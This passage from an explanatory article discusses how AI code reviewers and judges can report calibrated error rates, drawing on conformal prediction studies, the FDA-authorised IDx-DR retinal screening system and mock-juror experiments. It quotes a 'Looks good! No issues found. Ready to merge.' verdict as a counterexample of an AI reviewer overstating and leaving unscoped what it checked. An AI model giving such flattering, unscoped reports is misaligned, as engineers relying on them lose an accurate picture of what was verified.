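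Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on AI judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. With the limit set at 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts disagreed with people's choices. This confirms that the calculation works. However, the test favoured the rule because they split each dataset at random into cases for setting the threshold and cases for testing it.

The guarantee depends on the new case being similar to the test cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the test cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. In practice, the new case must come from the same source as the test cases. A new programming language, an update to the reviewer or an attacker who has studied it can break this assumption, and the formula's result won't show it.

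Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average across all cleared items. Suppose a reviewer clears 950 documentation edits with no defects and 50 payment changes, of which 10 are defective. Only 1% of the cleared items are defective, but a cleared payment change has a 20% chance of being defective. A team that clears both kinds of work would need a separate threshold for each.

Gan and colleagues studied test cases that come in related groups. In one collection, a standard method that treats every case as independent set a threshold that automated 98% of verdicts, with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, although the method is supposed to guarantee no more than 5%. Their own method resamples whole tasks when it sets the threshold, which avoids this problem but still assumes that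 new tasks resemble the old ones.

Their results are discouraging for clean verdicts. The method could often guarantee an error rate below 10% when a judge declared failure, but rarely a practical limit when the judge declared success. One likely reason is that every collection contained more failures than successes. The guarantee also varied by task. GPT-5.6 Sol could automatically reject 70% of attempts at web tasks within the limit, but none at a set of customer-service tasks. The judges couldn't safely decide any code repairs whose success depended on hidden tests, because the records they read didn't contain the answer.

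### A medical test with a well-worded negative

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without needing a clinician to interpret the images as well. The FDA's announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development as *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), gives the negative result as "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

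This eleven-word result includes the condition, the severity threshold for a positive, and the deadline for the next test. A patient with mild retinopathy can correctly receive it. The code-review equivalent might be "no bugs above low severity found; review again after the next edit".

The FDA's decision summary, available through Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, reports the AI's accuracy in a study of 900 patients at 10 clinics. Of the 819 whose results the researchers could fully analyse, expert readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198. The AI missed 25 of those 198, a miss rate of 12.6%. These 25 were among the 581 patients with a negative result, a false omission rate of 4.3%.

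That rate would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers deliberately recruited patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. If 10% of patients had the disease instead of 24%, about 1.5% of negative results would be wrong. The summary also reports that the AI caught every patient whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade, but missed 3 of the 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the retina.

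IDx-DR can also give no result when the images are too poor. Doctors must then retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. This is more sensible than calling these patients negative by default, because 10 of the 38 patients without a usable result (26%) had the disease, about six times the rate among patients with a negative result.

US law now requires this information for every device of the same type. Under eCFR's *Title 21*, the labelling must include performance for each possible output, with confidence intervals, and describe the patients and clinics in the test. The maker also needs a protocol that specifies how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. No comparable rule covers AI code reviewers, although many of their developers could publish the same kind of information.

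Even so, the official numbers don't apply everywhere. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the test on 875 hospital patients in Germany without dilating their pupils or retaking poor photographs. Staff couldn't obtain images from 10.5% of the patients, and the AI couldn't analyse the images from another 26.1%, so more than a third got no result. In the FDA study, where staff could retake photographs and dilate pupils, only 4% had images of insufficient quality. When the system gave a grade in the German study, it erred on the side of caution, overstating the severity in 41% of cases and understating it in 4.8%.

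The miss rate also depends on who decides what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded images by two sets of criteria. The AI missed 9% of cases under one set and 32% under the other, although only the definition of disease had changed. A developer who publishes a miss rate for serious bugs therefore needs to state who classified them as serious, and how.

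The FDA's treatment of updates is less reassuring. According to Innolitics, the agency cleared a changed version in 2021 based on software and usability tests, without new clinical data. That may have been reasonable for the changes involved, which included a new process for operators. But even a small change to a language model's instructions can shift the balance between misses and false alarms, so a team should retest the reviewer on its planted bugs before applying the old error rate to a new version.

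### What happens when people learn the error rate

The most relevant experiment suggests that publishing an AI's error rate could help the person who used the AI defend against a lawsuit, though developers may worry that it will help the lawyers who sue. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

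| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and they learned its false omission rate | About 33% |

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI is always right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who makes a mistake. If the stated false omission rate was low, jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed that even a very reliable AI missed must have been hard to see. In that case, disclosing a high rate might not have helped the radiologist.

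The study also measured blame, not whether people understood the number or relied on the AI appropriately, and it concerned a doctor's liability. If a company knew its reviewer missed 30% of dangerous commands and kept using it unsupervised, its own measurements might be used as evidence against it. But a company that promised "no issues" without measuring anything could also have to defend that promise.

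People who disagree with a published verdict can face legal risk. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) cite US experiments in which jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey in which 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode an AI. An engineer who holds back a change the AI has cleared could feel similar pressure. A stated error rate would give them a documented reason to look further.

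Requiring a person to look twice may not remove the liability. According to Penn State, a 2026 follow-up found that jurors' judgements depend on how the AI fits into the radiologist's workflow. But nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### Two verdicts on the same change

Suppose an AI reviewer examines a change to the code that calculates customers' refunds. A weak verdict would be:

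> ✅ Looks good! No issues found. Ready to merge.

A better one, with invented figures, would be:

> The reviewer found no serious bug in version 7 of the refund change. It read the changed files and ran 212 tests, which all passed. It could not determine whether refunds in foreign currencies are correct, because it could not open the exchange-rate service. Engineers rechecked 200 payment changes that this reviewer cleared between September and November and found serious bugs in 3 (1.5%; 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%). The sample is too small to estimate the rate of rarer, more damaging bugs. This standard review did not test the change on a copy of the live database, as a full review would. The verdict expires if anyone edits the change or updates the reviewer. A payments engineer must decide whether to merge.

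The weak verdict doesn't state its scope, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer found the handling of foreign currencies correct or never checked it. "Ready to merge" also turns a finding about the code into permission to merge it. The better verdict leaves that decision to a named kind of engineer and specifies what remains to be checked. It also names the full review, following Low and Boo's finding that readers understand a level of assurance better when the report compares it with the alternative.

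The better verdict is about 120 words long, and a programmer who sees it forty times a day will stop reading it. The parts that change with each review should therefore come first, and the sampling results, which change only every few months, could go behind a link. It is safer for software to act on the most important facts automatically than to rely on programmers to read them. The code-hosting site could refuse to merge any change marked "unable to conclude" until a person resolves the open question, and could cancel expired verdicts, as GitHub already does with Copilot's approval after new edits.

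Many teams won't have sampled their clearances yet. They can write "nobody has measured how often this reviewer misses bugs in payment code", so the engineer knows to read the change carefully. They shouldn't substitute the reviewer's own confidence or a figure from someone else's advertising.
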